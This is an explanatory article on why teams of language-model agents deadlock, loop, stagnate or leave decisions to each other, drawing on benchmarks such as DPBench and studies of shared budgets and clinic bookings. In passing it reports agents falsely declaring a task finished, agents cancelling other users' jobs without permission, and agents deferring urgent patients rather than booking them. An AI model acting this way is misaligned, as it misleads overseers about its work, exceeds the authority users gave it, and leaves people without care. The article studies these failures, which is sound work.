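# Deadlock and stagnation in groups of language-model agents: causes, detection, and whether added diversity restores progress

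## What it means for a group of AI agents to be stuck

Developers now often run several large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, together on one job. For example, one model writes code, a second reviews it, a third runs the tests, and a controlling program carries messages between them. Such a group can stop making progress while still costing money. The models may wait for one another, each leave the hard part to the rest, or repeat the same argument until the budget runs out. A common proposal is to make the members less alike, by using different models or instructions or by making their choices more random. Judging that proposal requires knowing what kind of stall the group is in and how to tell that it has ended.

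### Agents, rounds and shared context

An *agent* is a language model that a program calls repeatedly and that can send messages or use tools, for example to edit a file or run a command. The model keeps no memory between calls, so the program must include any information the agent needs in the input text, called the *context*. A *multi-agent system* is a group of agents that work on a shared task or draw on shared resources. The agents often all read one running record of messages, called a *shared context*. This is convenient, but it also means that if one early message is mistaken, every agent reads it each time it acts.

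The *orchestrator*, which may be an ordinary program or another agent, decides who acts next and when the work ends. A *round* is one turn in which every agent speaks or acts. Agents can act simultaneously, each seeing only what came before the round, or one after another, in which case the first speaker can anchor the others. Motger, Oriol and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Debate Strategies*, surveyed 141 studies and found the two arrangements about equally common, at 47% and 42% of designs.

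A *role* is a distinct duty or authority, such as that of a critic, tester or lead. A *persona* is an identity or style of thinking that an agent's prompt (its written instructions) gives it, such as that of a cautious engineer who distrusts clever code. Two reviewers can have the same role but different personas.

In *multi-agent debate*, agents answer a question, read one another's answers and revise their own over several rounds. A simpler alternative is a *majority vote*, which takes the most common of several independent answers. When a single model gives all the answers, this is called self-consistency. Many debates also end with a vote. Of the 97 designs in the survey with a formal rule for choosing the answer, 46% count votes and 21% continue until everyone agrees, usually with a limit on the number of rounds because the agents may never agree.

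### One program, four stalls

As a hypothetical example, three agents are repairing a billing program that fails nine of its forty tests. The coder edits the program, the reviewer accepts or rejects each edit, and the tester runs the tests and reports the results.

Suppose the reviewer is told to approve nothing without a test report, and the tester is told to run only approved edits. Either instruction would be sensible alone, but when the coder submits a fix, the reviewer and the tester wait for each other while the coder waits for a verdict. This is a *deadlock*, a state in which no agent can proceed because each waits for something another holds or must do. The textbook case is the Dining Philosophers problem, in which each diner holds one fork and waits for a neighbour's. *DPBench* (2026) turns this problem into a test for language-model agents.

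Cursor, a company that makes a code editor, had a milder version of this problem with real teams of coding agents. *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* (Lin, January 2026) describes agents that claimed tasks through a shared file, with a lock so that no two could take the same one. Agents held the lock too long or forgot to release it, and twenty of them slowed to the pace of two or three. Most of the slowdown was queueing, which delays work but doesn't stop it. Some agents, though, tried to take a lock they already held, and so were waiting for themselves to release it.

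The billing team could also get stuck without conflicting instructions. Suppose one of the nine failing tests is wrong because it expects an invoice dated 29 February 2023, a date that doesn't exist. The coder leaves the test alone because tests are the tester's responsibility. The tester reports the error but doesn't fix it, because the reviewer decides expected values. The reviewer does nothing because there is no edit to review. The team is stuck but not deadlocked, since nothing prevents any of the three agents from correcting the date, which would take a minute.

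A stuck team can be very busy. When Cursor's engineers replaced the locks with a looser scheme, the agents still avoided difficult tasks and made small, safe changes. Lin reports that, as a result, work continued for long periods without progress.

The third kind of stall is a loop, or *livelock*, in which agents keep acting but the task returns to the same few states. For example, the coder rounds every line of an invoice to the cent, and the reviewer rejects the edit because the total is now a cent off. The coder then rounds only the total, the reviewer objects that the individual lines look wrong, and the coder restores the first version. Agents can also get into a livelock without disagreeing. *CoAgent* (2026), a paper on agents that write to the same data, describes two agents, each of which is notified whenever the other changes something it relied on. Each agent repairs its own work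 in response, which disrupts the other's. This happens because there is no rule for whose work is settled first.

Definitions of livelock vary. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Deadlock Handling among Autonomous Mobile Robots* (2025), a robotics thesis, also applies the term to robots that keep dodging one another in new ways without returning to an earlier position. The narrower definition, which requires a repeated state, is more practical for language-model agents because text can vary endlessly, while a machine can check whether the program has returned to an earlier state.

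The fourth kind of stall is *stagnation*: continued activity that no longer improves the result, whether the agents agree or disagree. For example, the billing agents discuss why the remaining tests fail. In the first round they suspect time zones, in the second they add daylight saving, and by the fourth they are distinguishing the server's midnight from the customer's. No message repeats an earlier one, but the same tests still fail. One cause of stagnation is *premature consensus*, which is agreement reached before the agents have used the available evidence or considered the alternatives. The billing agents' consensus would be premature if all three immediately settled on time zones when the tester could have rerun one test with the clock set to a fixed time and seen it still fail. It would be premature even if time zones later proved to be the cause.

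Actual incidents don't always fit these categories. *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* (Carlini, February 2026) describes sixteen agents, all running Anthropic's model Claude, that got stuck when they tried to compile the Linux kernel. The identical agents each made the same reasonable choice about what to do next, so they all hit the same bug, fixed it and then overwrote each other's fixes. None of them waited or argued, and they had no shared discussion in which to argue.

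### What counts as progress

All these descriptions depend on a notion of progress, and the useful one is a change in the state of the task that somebody can check without asking the agents. For the billing program, it is the rise in passing tests from 31 to 40. Carlini put most of his effort on the compiler project into this kind of check, and warned that the verifier must be nearly perfect or Claude will solve the wrong problem. The check can be quite crude. *CUDABeaver* (2026), a benchmark in which models debug code for graphics processors, infers a lack of progress when the type of error and its main signature stay the same from one attempt to the next.

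*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) defines stagnation as a loop that runs without getting closer to the goal, and suggests tracking tests passed, subtasks completed or lines of code changed. Lines changed is a bad measure of progress because the agents in the rounding dispute change lines in every round and still get no closer to the goal.

Even a good measure of progress can mislead if it is taken too early. *Towards self-driving codebases*, a later post by Lin, describes a run in which agents split a large codebase into many separate parts. The code was badly broken for a while, but within a few days the agents had brought it closer to working again. Anyone who checked after an hour would have concluded that the team was stuck or even going backwards.

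Progress is harder to judge when agents debate a question, because there are no tests to run. Researchers who have an answer key can check afterwards whether the third round improved on the second. When nobody knows the answer yet, operators rely on signs that are easier to observe, such as whether the agents are busy, agree with each other, or have finished.

Busyness is the weakest of these signs of progress. Carlini notes that Claude cannot tell time and will spend hours running tests instead of making progress. Even a steady supply of new ideas can mislead. Ran, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *An important Bottleneck in LLM Optimizers*, studied programs in which a language model repeatedly proposes solutions and receives scores. These programs are search procedures, not teams of agents in conversation, but the point applies to teams too. A run could keep producing new molecules while nearly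 all the good ones were variations on one or two chemical skeletons. Of the 161 runs the researchers could assess, 78% showed some evidence of this kind of collapse, and 55% showed strong evidence: a narrow set of design ideas, a long plateau, and a known better solution that the run was still far from reaching.

Agreement is not reliable evidence that a group has succeeded, although people often do converge on the truth. In *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Pitre, Hou and colleagues (2026) compared 3,211 failed debates with 500 successful ones and found premature consensus in 71% of the failures and 20% of the successes. A monitor that treats unanimity as success would therefore have approved many of the failures. The failed groups also left their errors uncorrected much more often, though about 91% of the successful debates contained at least one error and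 faulty reasoning was equally common in both groups. A language model labelled the debates, using a prompt for the successful ones that did not reveal how they had ended. Human annotators largely confirmed its labels on a sample of 200 failures, but calling a consensus "premature" remains a judgement about a transcript.

An agent's announcement that the work is done does not establish that it is. An early attempt at Cursor's browser project used a single agent, which frequently stopped and declared success while far from finished. Lin recounts that a lead agent with too many duties later did much the same. Agents can also continue too long. *Sentry* (2026), a paper on helping agents recover from failures, lists both stopping too early and continuing after the task is effectively complete among its "progress failures". When a debate ends because it reached a cap on rounds, the ending gives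 no information about the answer.

### How often it happens

*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, a paper from the 2025 NeurIPS machine-learning conference, gives the best-known count of failures in agent groups. It draws on 150 traces, the full logs of agents at work, and sorts the failures into fourteen kinds under three headings: poor system design, misalignment between agents, and weak checking of results. The scheme is called MAST, for Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy. Three annotators independently labelled 15 traces and reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.88, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect, so the categories are clear enough for different readers to apply consistently. The paper also describes a language-model judge built to label traces at scale. The resulting collection holds more than 1,600 annotated traces from seven frameworks, the software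 kits for building agent teams.

Repeated steps made up 15.7% of the failures in MAST, not recognising when to stop made up 12.4%, and stopping too early made up 6.2%. These are shares of all recorded failures, not of runs. The models tested belong to the generation of GPT-4 and Claude 3, so the figures are not a guide to current rates. MAST has no category for circular waits or for debates that continue without improving, so it does not measure how common those are.

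A repeated step does not always mean a stall. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) applied the MAST labels to newer models carrying out investigations. Google's Gemini-3-Flash repeated steps in 71% of its successful traces and 59% of its failed ones. Some of this repetition is evidently how these agents explore, much as a programmer reruns the same command after every small change. The test for a stall is whether anything checkable changed between repetitions.

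### Diversity from the start and diversity after a stall

Operators can make agents differ by giving them separate personas or roles, by building a *mixed-model team* whose members run on different underlying models, or by raising the *temperature*, the setting that controls how random a model's choice of next token is. They can also choose when to introduce these differences, which studies often overlook. The billing team could have a reviewer that runs on a different company's model from the first round, which is *initial diversity*. Or the team could start as three copies of one model, and the orchestrator could replace the reviewer only after the number of passing tests has not changed for five rounds, which is *injected diversity*.

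Using a different reviewer from the start and swapping one in after the group is stuck can have different effects, even when the new reviewer is the same model in both cases. A reviewer present from the start may keep the group from fixating on time zones. One added in round six first reads five rounds of confident discussion about time zones, and may focus on them too. Stuck runs also contain a disproportionate share of hard problems, so a method that helps on average could do nothing for them.

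*GRACE* (2026), a system in which parallel agents answer questions about tables of data, uses both initial and injected diversity. At the start, the first agent has no persona, which keeps the model's most likely answer in the pool, and each additional agent gets one of four fixed personas. If the system rejects the answers, it shifts the personas by one place before trying again, so an agent whose persona led to a bad answer gets a different one. *"Theater of Mind" for LLMs* (2026) proposes a purer form of injection, in which a program measures how similar the group's recent thoughts have become and raises the temperature as variety falls.

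Such designs are unusual. In the debates that Motger and colleagues surveyed, explicit personas generally come from a panel fixed in advance or from an automatic step that fits them to the task. Methods described as diversity injection do not always add variety after a search stalls, either. Ran and colleagues define diversity injection as broadening the pool of candidates through more random search or outside sources, and they call it the usual response to a plateau. But variants that use a higher temperature or several models from the first step can only test whether variety prevents a collapse, not whether it would rescue a search that has already collapsed. These measures did little to prevent collapse, and 74% of the 65 molecular runs that used them still showed evidence of it.

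Final accuracy, which most studies report, does not show whether a team stalled less often or got out of more stalls. Suppose a team of identical agents repairs 60 of 100 programs and a mixed team repairs 66. The mixed team may have stalled less often, it may include a model that is better at repairing programs, or it may have stalled just as often but got out of six more stalls. Only the last is *recovery*, meaning that the checkable state of the task starts to improve again after a stall. Recovery does not guarantee a correct result, because a group can resume progress, pass two more tests and then stall again.

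To measure recovery, an experimenter has to let groups get stuck, confirm the stall with an outside check, and then randomly assign the stuck runs to continue unchanged, receive a new model or persona, or start afresh, all with the same number of tokens remaining. The unchanged runs are essential because some stalls end by themselves.

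## Circular waits over shared resources

Deadlock has the longest history of the four stalls. Operating-system designers encountered it in the 1960s, when computers began to run several programs at once, and they worked out what causes it and how to prevent it. The standard account is *System Deadlocks* (Coffman, Elphick and Shoshani, 1971), which lists four conditions that hold in every deadlock. The paper deals with resources such as tape drives and disk files, but the conditions apply to anything that competes for resources. One of its examples is a traffic jam in which cars fill the streets around a block and each needs the space occupied by the car ahead.

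### The four conditions

Suppose one coding agent has locked the file that computes tax and now needs the file that prints invoices. A second agent has locked the invoice file and now needs the tax file. Neither can go on, because all four conditions hold:

1. *Mutual exclusion*: only one agent at a time can use each file.
2. *Hold and wait*: each agent keeps the file it has while it waits for the other.
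3. *No preemption*: nobody can take a file from an agent that has not finished with it.
4. *Circular wait*: the agents form a closed chain, in which each holds something that the next one needs.

The chain can be any length. When one of Cursor's agents tried to take a lock it already held, it formed a chain of one. Agents can also wait for finished work instead of a file, as in the billing team, where the reviewer's approval and the tester's report take the place of the two files.

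Since a deadlock needs all four conditions, removing any one prevents it. Some resources, such as a file being updated, need mutual exclusion, but Coffman and colleagues credit Havender with a way to remove each of the other three conditions. A program can request everything it needs at once and start only when it has everything, though this may leave resources idle for long periods. A program that cannot get its next resource can give up what it holds and ask for everything again, which is convenient only when its half-finished work is easy to save and restore. Or designers can number the resources and allow programs to request them only in increasing order.

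The numbering prevents deadlock because in any circular wait at least one agent must hold a higher-numbered resource while waiting for a lower-numbered one, which the rule forbids. If the tax file is number 1 and the invoice file is number 2, the second agent has to get the tax file first. When it finds that file locked, it waits without holding the invoice file, so the first agent can take the invoice file and finish. But an agent must know in advance which files it will need, and a coding agent often finds out halfway through a repair.

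Designers can have the system enforce such a rule, or they can ask every program to follow it. With language-model agents, an orchestrator can enforce the rule by refusing requests made out of order. Designers can instead state the rule in the prompt, which helps only if the agents obey it.

### Why identical philosophers stay stuck

Edsger Dijkstra's *Hierarchical Ordering of Sequential Processes* (1971) sets out the rules of the Dining Philosophers problem. Five philosophers sit around a table and alternate between thinking and eating spaghetti. There is one fork between each pair of neighbours, and eating takes two forks. In the obvious program, a hungry philosopher picks up the left fork, then the right fork, eats, and puts both down. If all five get hungry at the same moment, each takes the left fork, and none can pick up the right fork because a neighbour is holding it.

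Dijkstra's own remedy removes hold and wait, so no philosopher ever holds just one fork. A philosopher first registers as hungry and starts eating only if neither neighbour is eating. Whenever a philosopher finishes, the program checks whether either neighbour can now start, and a shared lock allows only one such check at a time. Dijkstra warned that two philosophers could still time their meals so that the one between them starves. In a team of agents, the project could likewise advance while one member never gets to save its work.

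This remedy relies on a lock that all five philosophers share. Lehmann and Rabin (1981), in *On the Advantages of Free Choice*, considered philosophers who have no central record, cannot talk to each other, run the same program and start in the same state. They proved that no deterministic program can guarantee freedom from deadlock under these conditions. In their proof, a scheduler repeatedly goes around the table, letting each philosopher take one small step per pass. The philosophers' states match at the start of each pass, so they all take the same step and their states still match at the end. If one philosopher were eating at that point, all of them would be. This is impossible because neighbours share a fork, so nobody ever eats.

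The philosophers lack *symmetry breaking*, which is a rule, chance event or negotiation that makes identical agents act differently. In Lehmann and Rabin's solution, each hungry philosopher flips a coin to choose the left or right fork, waits for that fork and picks it up. If the other fork is free, the philosopher takes it and eats. If not, the philosopher puts the first fork down and flips again. Lehmann and Rabin proved that deadlock then has probability zero, even if an adversary who has seen every past flip chooses who moves next. A single philosopher can still starve.

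The philosophers need both the coin flip and the rule that they put down the first fork if the second is taken. If they held on to the first fork, an unlucky set of flips would deadlock them permanently. Without the coin, five philosophers acting in step would repeatedly take the left fork, find the right one taken and put the left one down, which is a livelock.

If five agents all follow one rule, such as "left first", they always pick the same side. If each picks a side by a fair coin instead, all five pick the same side with probability 2 × (1/2)⁵, or 1/16. A little randomness helps much less on a single try. Agents that each go left 90% of the time, independently, still all pick the same side on 59% of first tries. But if they put their forks down and try again after each failure, the chance of failing five times in a row is only about 7%.

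Progress that is guaranteed with probability one can also be slow. *Randomised Dining Philosophers*, a page from the PRISM project, which makes software for checking systems with random behaviour, cites a bound proved by Lynch, Saias and Segala. If no philosopher who is trying to eat waits more than one time unit for a turn, somebody eats within 13 time units with probability at least 1/8. The bound applies again after each failure, so the chance that nobody has eaten after 130 units is at most (7/8)¹⁰, or about 26%. This is a worst case, but if every step is a paid call to a language model, a numbering rule that needs no retries looks attractive.

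Herescu and Palamidessi (2001), in *On the generalized dining philosophers problem*, showed that Lehmann and Rabin's programs fail when philosophers and forks can be connected in any pattern rather than only in a ring, and proposed a program that uses random priorities instead. Agents working on a codebase rarely share files in a ring, so Lehmann and Rabin's coin-flip method may not protect them.

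### Language models at the table

*DPBench* tests copies of one language model on Dijkstra's dining philosophers problem. On each turn, an agent can grab the left fork, grab the right fork, release whatever it holds, or wait. It sees who holds the two forks beside it and how many meals it has eaten. An agent that holds both forks at the end of a timestep automatically eats a meal, and both forks go back on the table. An episode lasts at most 30 timesteps.

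In simultaneous play, if two agents reach for the same fork, the lower-numbered agent gets it. In sequential play, the agents act in a fixed order. The default prompt explains the rules and tells the agents to avoid deadlock and aim for as many meals as possible, shared fairly, but it does not explain how to coordinate.

The researchers count an episode as a deadlock if every fork is in somebody's hand and nobody holds two. They also count episodes that run out of time before every philosopher has eaten a target number of meals. They tested five models from 2025, plus a baseline that picks a legal action at random, in 20 or 30 episodes each. These are the results with five philosophers, the default prompt and no messages:

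| Agent | Episodes per mode | Deadlock, simultaneous (95% interval) | Group meals per timestep, simultaneous | Deadlock, sequential |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 30 | 13.3% (5.3–29.7) | 0.303 | 0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 20 | 25.0% (11.2–46.9) | 0.446 | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 20 | 55.0% (34.2–74.2) | 0.455 | 60.0% |
| Grok 4.1 | 20 | 70.0% (48.1–85.5) | 0.437 | 25.0% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 30 | 76.7% (59.1–88.2) | 0.271 | 0% |
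| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 30 | 90.0% (74.4–96.5) | 0.146 | 0% |

In simultaneous play, every model deadlocked more often than the random baseline, although GPT-5.2's interval overlaps it. The theory predicts this because five copies of a competent model, given the same view of the table, tend to come to the same sensible conclusion, while random agents seldom all reach in the same direction. The intervals are too wide to rank the models. Among the four that deadlocked most, Claude and Gemini are the only pair whose intervals do not overlap, and the gap is 0.2 percentage points.

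Deadlock rates also don't fully measure how well a group did. Claude's groups deadlocked more than twice as often as GPT-5.2's but ate slightly more, presumably because many of them ate a lot before they deadlocked. The random agents deadlocked least but ate only moderately because they wasted many moves.

### When the agents take turns

Most of the agents never deadlocked in sequential play, which the researchers attribute to the schedule breaking the symmetry. That cannot be the whole reason, because the scheduler in Lehmann and Rabin's proof also lets the philosophers move one at a time. Suppose five agents take turns, and each of the first four sees two free forks and takes the left one. The fifth then sees that the first agent already holds the fork on its right. If the fifth waits, the fourth can pick up a second fork and eat. If the fifth takes its left fork anyway, all five deadlock.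 Taking turns therefore gives the fifth agent the information it needs to avoid deadlock, but the agent still has to act on it.

Claude Opus 4.5 deadlocked in 60% of its sequential episodes (38.7–78.1). In those episodes it waited on about 36% of its moves, compared with 11% for Gemini in the same setting. The Claude agents alternated between waiting and trying to pick up forks they couldn't get. No agent obtained two forks or put one down before time ran out. Grok 4.1 showed a milder version of the same pattern. The researchers expect that a higher temperature or a prompt discouraging waiting would help, but they tested neither.

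The zero deadlock rates in the sequential column are less impressive than they look. The groups that never deadlocked averaged only 1.4 to 3.5 meals per episode among five philosophers, so at least one usually did not eat. Under the written rule about running out of time, many of these episodes should have counted as deadlocks, but evidently they did not. The paper also describes a sequential timestep both as a full pass around the table and as a single philosopher's move. The low meal counts fit the second description better, and it would give each philosopher only six moves in which to get stuck.

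### What ended Gemini's deadlocks

The researchers then kept Gemini 2.5 Flash, the model that deadlocked most, and changed its circumstances, always in simultaneous play. Except in the last row, there are five agents:

| Condition | Episodes | Deadlock (95% interval) | Group meals per timestep |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default prompt, no messages | 30 | 90.0% (74.4–96.5) | 0.146 |
| One message round | 30 | 86.7% (70.3–94.7) | 0.141 |
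| Three message rounds | 20 | 0% (0–16.1) | 0.557 |
| Five message rounds | 20 | 5.0% (0.9–23.6) | 0.532 |
| Memory of three timesteps | 20 | 85.0% (64.0–94.8) | 0.146 |
| Memory of five timesteps | 20 | 90.0% (69.9–97.2) | 0.272 |
| Memory of three timesteps, one message round | 20 | 80.0% (58.4–91.9) | 0.168 |
| Minimal prompt | 20 | 100% (83.9–100) | 0 |
| Prompt to predict the neighbours | 20 | 5.0% (0.9–23.6) | 0.585 |
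| Prompt to wait irregularly | 20 | 0% (0–16.1) | 0.275 |
| Prompt with an odd/even rule | 20 | 0% (0–16.1) | 0.733 |
| Ten agents, default prompt | 30 | 10.0% (3.5–25.6) | 1.111 |

The odd/even rule did best among the groups of five. Even-numbered philosophers take the right fork first, and odd-numbered ones take the left fork first. Deadlock requires everyone to hold a fork on the same side, so it cannot occur if everyone follows the rule. The researchers call this resource ordering, although the rule numbers the philosophers, not the forks. The rule required no extra model calls and produced five times as many meals as the default.

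It was also the least fair condition in the Gemini experiments, scoring 0.409 on a scale where 1 means equal shares. This is probably because philosophers 0 and 1 both reach first for the fork between them, as do 2 and 3, and the lower-numbered philosopher wins every tie. A high fairness score doesn't always mean a group did well, because groups in which nobody eats also score 1.

The irregular-waiting prompt comes closest to Lehmann and Rabin's coin flip. It tells agents to sometimes wait a turn or two instead of always grabbing at once. This prevented every deadlock, but the groups ate about as little as random players did. The researchers blame a rule that makes philosopher 0 miss some meals, but their published prompt contains no such rule, and waiting alone seems enough to explain the loss.

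A third prompt asked each agent to predict what its neighbours would do before choosing. Only one episode in twenty deadlocked, which the researchers attribute to agents reasoning about others, without any rule for coordinating. But the prompt also included advice to consider waiting if everyone was likely to grab at the same time, so the result reflects both that hint and the instruction to think about the neighbours. With the minimal prompt, which removed the goal and every mention of deadlock, all twenty groups deadlocked before any agent had eaten.

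One round of messages between agents made no detectable difference to the deadlocks, but three rounds ended them. If five identical agents announce their plans at the same time, they are likely to announce the same plan, and they need at least one more exchange to notice the conflict and change their plans.

The printed prompts point to another possible reason. In the single-round condition, an agent appears to write its message and choose its action in the same reply, so the message would come too late to affect that move, although the paper's description puts the messages first. With three rounds, Gemini's agents did what they had announced 76.2% of the time. If each agent's failures to do so were independent, all five followed through on only about a quarter of moves. That was enough, because a single agent reaching the other way prevents the deadlock. Three rounds required four to five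 times as many model calls per episode.

Memory didn't help. A possible reason, based on the theory, is that identical agents that have been through the same events remember the same things, so they still have no reason to act differently. Combining memory with three message rounds might work better, but nobody tested that.

### Why ten agents locked less than five

Near-identical choices do not fully explain why doubling the group from five agents to ten cut Gemini's deadlocks from 90% to 10%. If each agent independently reaches for the usual side with probability *p*, a 90% deadlock rate with five agents means that *p*⁵ = 0.9, so *p* is about 0.98. With ten agents, the rate should be *p*¹⁰, which is 0.9², or 81%. If the agents' choices were perfectly correlated instead, the rate would stay at 90%. The observed 10%, with an interval that ends at 25.6%, is far from both. Llama 4 Maverick's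 rate fell from 76.7% to 16.7%, whereas independent choices would have reduced it only to about 59%.

The researchers point out that the locked arrangement makes up a smaller share of the possible arrangements when there are more diners. This explanation works for random players, whose 13.3% deadlock rate should drop to about 2% with ten diners, and who did not deadlock in 30 episodes at that size. It explains less about agents that nearly always make the same choice, since they would tend toward the locked arrangement however many others were possible.

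The simple account may be wrong to treat the whole episode as a single choice. Gemini's thirty groups of five ate about 131 meals. Even if the three groups that never deadlocked had each eaten 22, the best rate in the paper for five philosophers, the groups that did deadlock must have eaten roughly half of the meals. Those groups therefore made some grabs without deadlocking before they failed.

Suppose the table can lock on fifteen occasions in an episode, since a meal takes two moves and there are 30 timesteps. A 14% risk on each occasion then gives a 90% risk of deadlock over the episode. With ten independent agents, the risk on each occasion would be 0.14², or about 2%, which gives 26% over the episode. That is much closer to the observed 10%, though still too high. The benchmark's public logs record every move, so anyone could check how often all ten agents reached in the same direction.

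These results don't show that adding agents is a general remedy for deadlock. The extra philosophers came with their own forks, but when a company adds agents to a project, they usually have to compete for the same files. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and colleagues, 2026) reports that agents stalled as teams grew in four other shared tasks.

### From breaking symmetry to adding diversity

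*DPBench* doesn't directly test whether diverse teams avoid deadlock. Every group consisted of copies of one model at its provider's default temperature. Mixing models, such as Claude and Gemini, might help if they preferred to start on different sides, but not if they all preferred the left. Apart from group size, the changes that reduced deadlock were tested only on Gemini, with 20 episodes per condition. Even zero deadlocks in 20 episodes is compatible with a true deadlock rate of 16%.

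The benchmark also measures whether agents prevent deadlock, not whether they recover from it. The agents had their rules and message rounds from the first move, and an episode counts as a deadlock as soon as all five hold one fork each, even if one of them would have put its fork down on the next turn. In theory, adding an agent that thinks differently after that point would help only if it led one of the five to release its fork. An orchestrator could break the deadlock without any added diversity by taking a fork from one of them.

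In larger groups, many copies of a model can make the same choice even when they have far more options than left and right. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes 30 agents that started at the same time to build a game in a shared code repository. Eighteen of them created a branch, a separate line of work, with the same name, "mvp-game-loop". In another experiment, agents that were free to build anything impressive mostly chose either a ray tracer (a program that renders realistic images) or a compiler able to compile itself. The agents could message one another throughout, but those with similar projects still ran into similar failures.

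This crowding can block most access to a shared resource without any circular wait. Anthropic had agents manage queues of jobs for a system with limited bandwidth. When the agents had no other way to coordinate, they wrote programs that requested a slot 30 times a second. In one run, the system accepted 117 of 2.4 million requests, or about one in 20,000. Asking more often is reasonable for one agent but ruinous when every agent does it. Taking turns would have solved the problem, and so would long enough random delays between requests. Anthropic suggests a central forum where agents can agree on such rules, but warns that its success depends on the agents' prompts and motivations and on how readily the model collaborates.

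Agents can also avoid conflict by sharing less. In a later version of the game experiment, with up to 80 agents, two older Claude models proposed hundreds of conflicting changes and abandoned most of them. Two newer models, Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview, got most of their changes accepted, but mainly because each agent kept to its own files. Of the five models, only Sonnet 5 had a high acceptance rate while also doing substantial work on shared files. Each group consisted of copies of a single model, so diversity cannot explain the improvement.

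Anthropic expects agents outside the laboratory to vary more because they will have different histories and won't all be Claude. That is plausible, but agents in the same situation may still make the same choice. The experiments did not include a mixed group for comparison.

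## Teams in which nobody acts

A team can also stall when no resource is locked, as the billing team did when each agent left the impossible invoice date for another to correct. Social psychologists call this *diffusion of responsibility*. John Darley and Bibb Latané studied it in 1968 among bystanders to emergencies, who are less likely to help when others who could help are present. Agents can stall this way without anything like human reluctance. If each agent's instructions cover only one part of the work, nobody's instructions may cover a decision that affects every part.

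In *Worse Together*, Paliskara and colleagues studied groups in which each agent works for a different person. They compared a *coordinator*, a single agent that serves every user, with teams in which each user has a separate agent. Some teams could exchange messages, while the silent teams could not. The models were two versions of Claude (Opus 5 and Sonnet 5), two of GPT-5.6 (sol and terra) and Qwen3.8-max, though only the two Claude models took part in all four tasks. These are their average results, with Opus 5 first:

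| Task | What the users share | Measure of success | Coordinator | Team with messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token budget | An overnight budget for model calls | Value of finished jobs, as a share of the best possible | 64% / 32% | 30% / 12% |
| Merge queue | Machines that test code before a release | Value of merged changes, as a share of the best possible | 92% / 93% | 81% / 78% |
| Clinic | A fully booked calendar | Urgent patients booked in time, with any displaced patient rebooked | 84% / 74% | 71% / 65% |
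| Group order | A food order or a booking | Groups that honour one user's particular request | 88% / 75% | 44% / 37% |

Of the 77 scenarios, the 74 outside the merge queue form a benchmark called MAMUBench. The researchers chose the arrangement in each run, so giving each user a separate agent caused the gaps, but why it did so is less certain.

### When doing nothing spends the budget

In the budget task, 4 to 16 researchers have queued more jobs than their shared budget covers, and the jobs start by themselves. In one scenario, four people's jobs need 288 million tokens and the budget is 100 million. By the scenario's figures, if no agent stops anything, the budget runs out after a little over five hours with most jobs only a third done, and those jobs earn nothing. Any agent can cancel any job, and the user with the largest request has told her agent that the request can wait until Friday.

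In teams of four, 66% of Sonnet 5 agents and 82% of GPT-5.6-sol agents acted at least once, but in teams of sixteen, only 10% and 25% did. Despite the twelve extra agents, the number of active agents per team fell from about 2.6 to 1.6 for Sonnet 5 and rose only from about 3.3 to 4 for GPT-5.6-sol. In 96% of GPT-5.6-terra's sixteen-agent episodes, nobody attempted any action in the final third of the night. Silent teams did worst, achieving 7% of the best possible value for Opus 5 and 2% for Sonnet 5.

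Larger teams scored lower, and their lower scores were associated with lower participation, a later first action and, most strongly, spending on unfinished jobs. These associations don't establish cause, and teams of different sizes also worked on different scenarios. Participation may have fallen partly because of how the test handles time. Agents take turns, and an agent can let an hour of simulated time pass several times in one turn. An agent watching its own jobs can therefore use up much of the night before the others get a turn.

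GPT and Qwen agents stopped or shrank a colleague's jobs without permission 3.9 to 7.1 times per episode, while Sonnet 5 did so 0.59 times and Opus 5 never did. Episodes with such interference usually scored higher than other episodes of the same scenario. Reluctance to interfere may therefore contribute to the stall, although few users would want a colleague's agent to cancel their work without asking.

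### Patients whose facts an agent had

In the clinic, agents often had the information they needed and still did not make the booking. The calendar is full, so an agent must move a routine appointment to fit in an urgent patient. In one scenario, a 77-year-old man who takes the blood thinner warfarin calls to postpone next week's blood test. Later his daughter calls a different agent about her own inhaler and mentions that he started an antibiotic last night. According to his record, he needs a test on the day he starts any medicine that interacts with warfarin, but an agent can't tell from either call alone that he needs one today.

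When the facts were scattered across calls like this, Opus 5's teams missed the deadline for 1,034 of 4,180 urgent patients. For 80% of the missed patients, some agent had every relevant fact by the end of the episode, and for 57% the acting agent had them all at its last action. Across all patients, including those booked in time, the figures were only somewhat higher, at 89% and 66%. Missing information therefore explains little of Opus 5's failure. It matters more for Sonnet 5, since some agent had every relevant fact by the end for only 47% of the patients its teams missed.

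The agents rarely ignored these patients. Opus 5 mostly booked them for a later day, and Sonnet 5 mostly offered something else, such as a place on the waiting list or self-care advice. Both responses let the agents deal with every call without making the decision that mattered, which was to move a routine patient.

GPT-5.6-terra's silent teams came closer to literally doing nothing. The program that runs the test retires an agent for the rest of the episode after five empty replies in a row, and it retired agents in 118 of 120 episodes. In the scenarios with scattered facts, 75 calls then went unanswered. These included calls from at least 63 of the 1,045 urgent patients, and none of these patients got an appointment in time. The rule prevented retired agents from resuming work, but an orchestrator could have passed their calls to another agent.

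Letting agents message one another did not solve the problem. Teams without messaging did as well as or better than teams with it for every model except GPT-5.6-terra. Opus 5 teams succeeded with 81% of patients without messaging and 69.5% with it. Agents without messaging could still read one another's notes on patients' records, which was not possible in the budget task.

### Giving somebody the decision

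For the budget task, Paliskara and colleagues added a *team lead*, an agent with no jobs of its own that directs the others. In one version only the lead could change jobs, and in the other it could only advise. Both versions raised scores by 13 to 57 percentage points at every team size. With an instruction to rank jobs strictly by value, teams with a lead even beat the coordinator in groups of four and eight.

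That comparison favours the lead, which was always told to use tokens where they did the most good and not to aim for equal shares. The coordinator was told only to do its best for everyone. The experiment therefore shows that a lead with a rule for choosing helps, but it does not show whether a lead without one would.

The merge queue separates the lead from the rule. Four users each want a code change merged before a release, and there isn't enough testing time for all four, so somebody has to drop out. In the hardest scenario, which has a single test machine, teams achieved these shares of the best possible value:

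| Condition | Opus 5 | Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Coordinator | 79% | 79% |
| Team | 65% | 55% |
| Team with a lead but no guidance | 38% | 44% |
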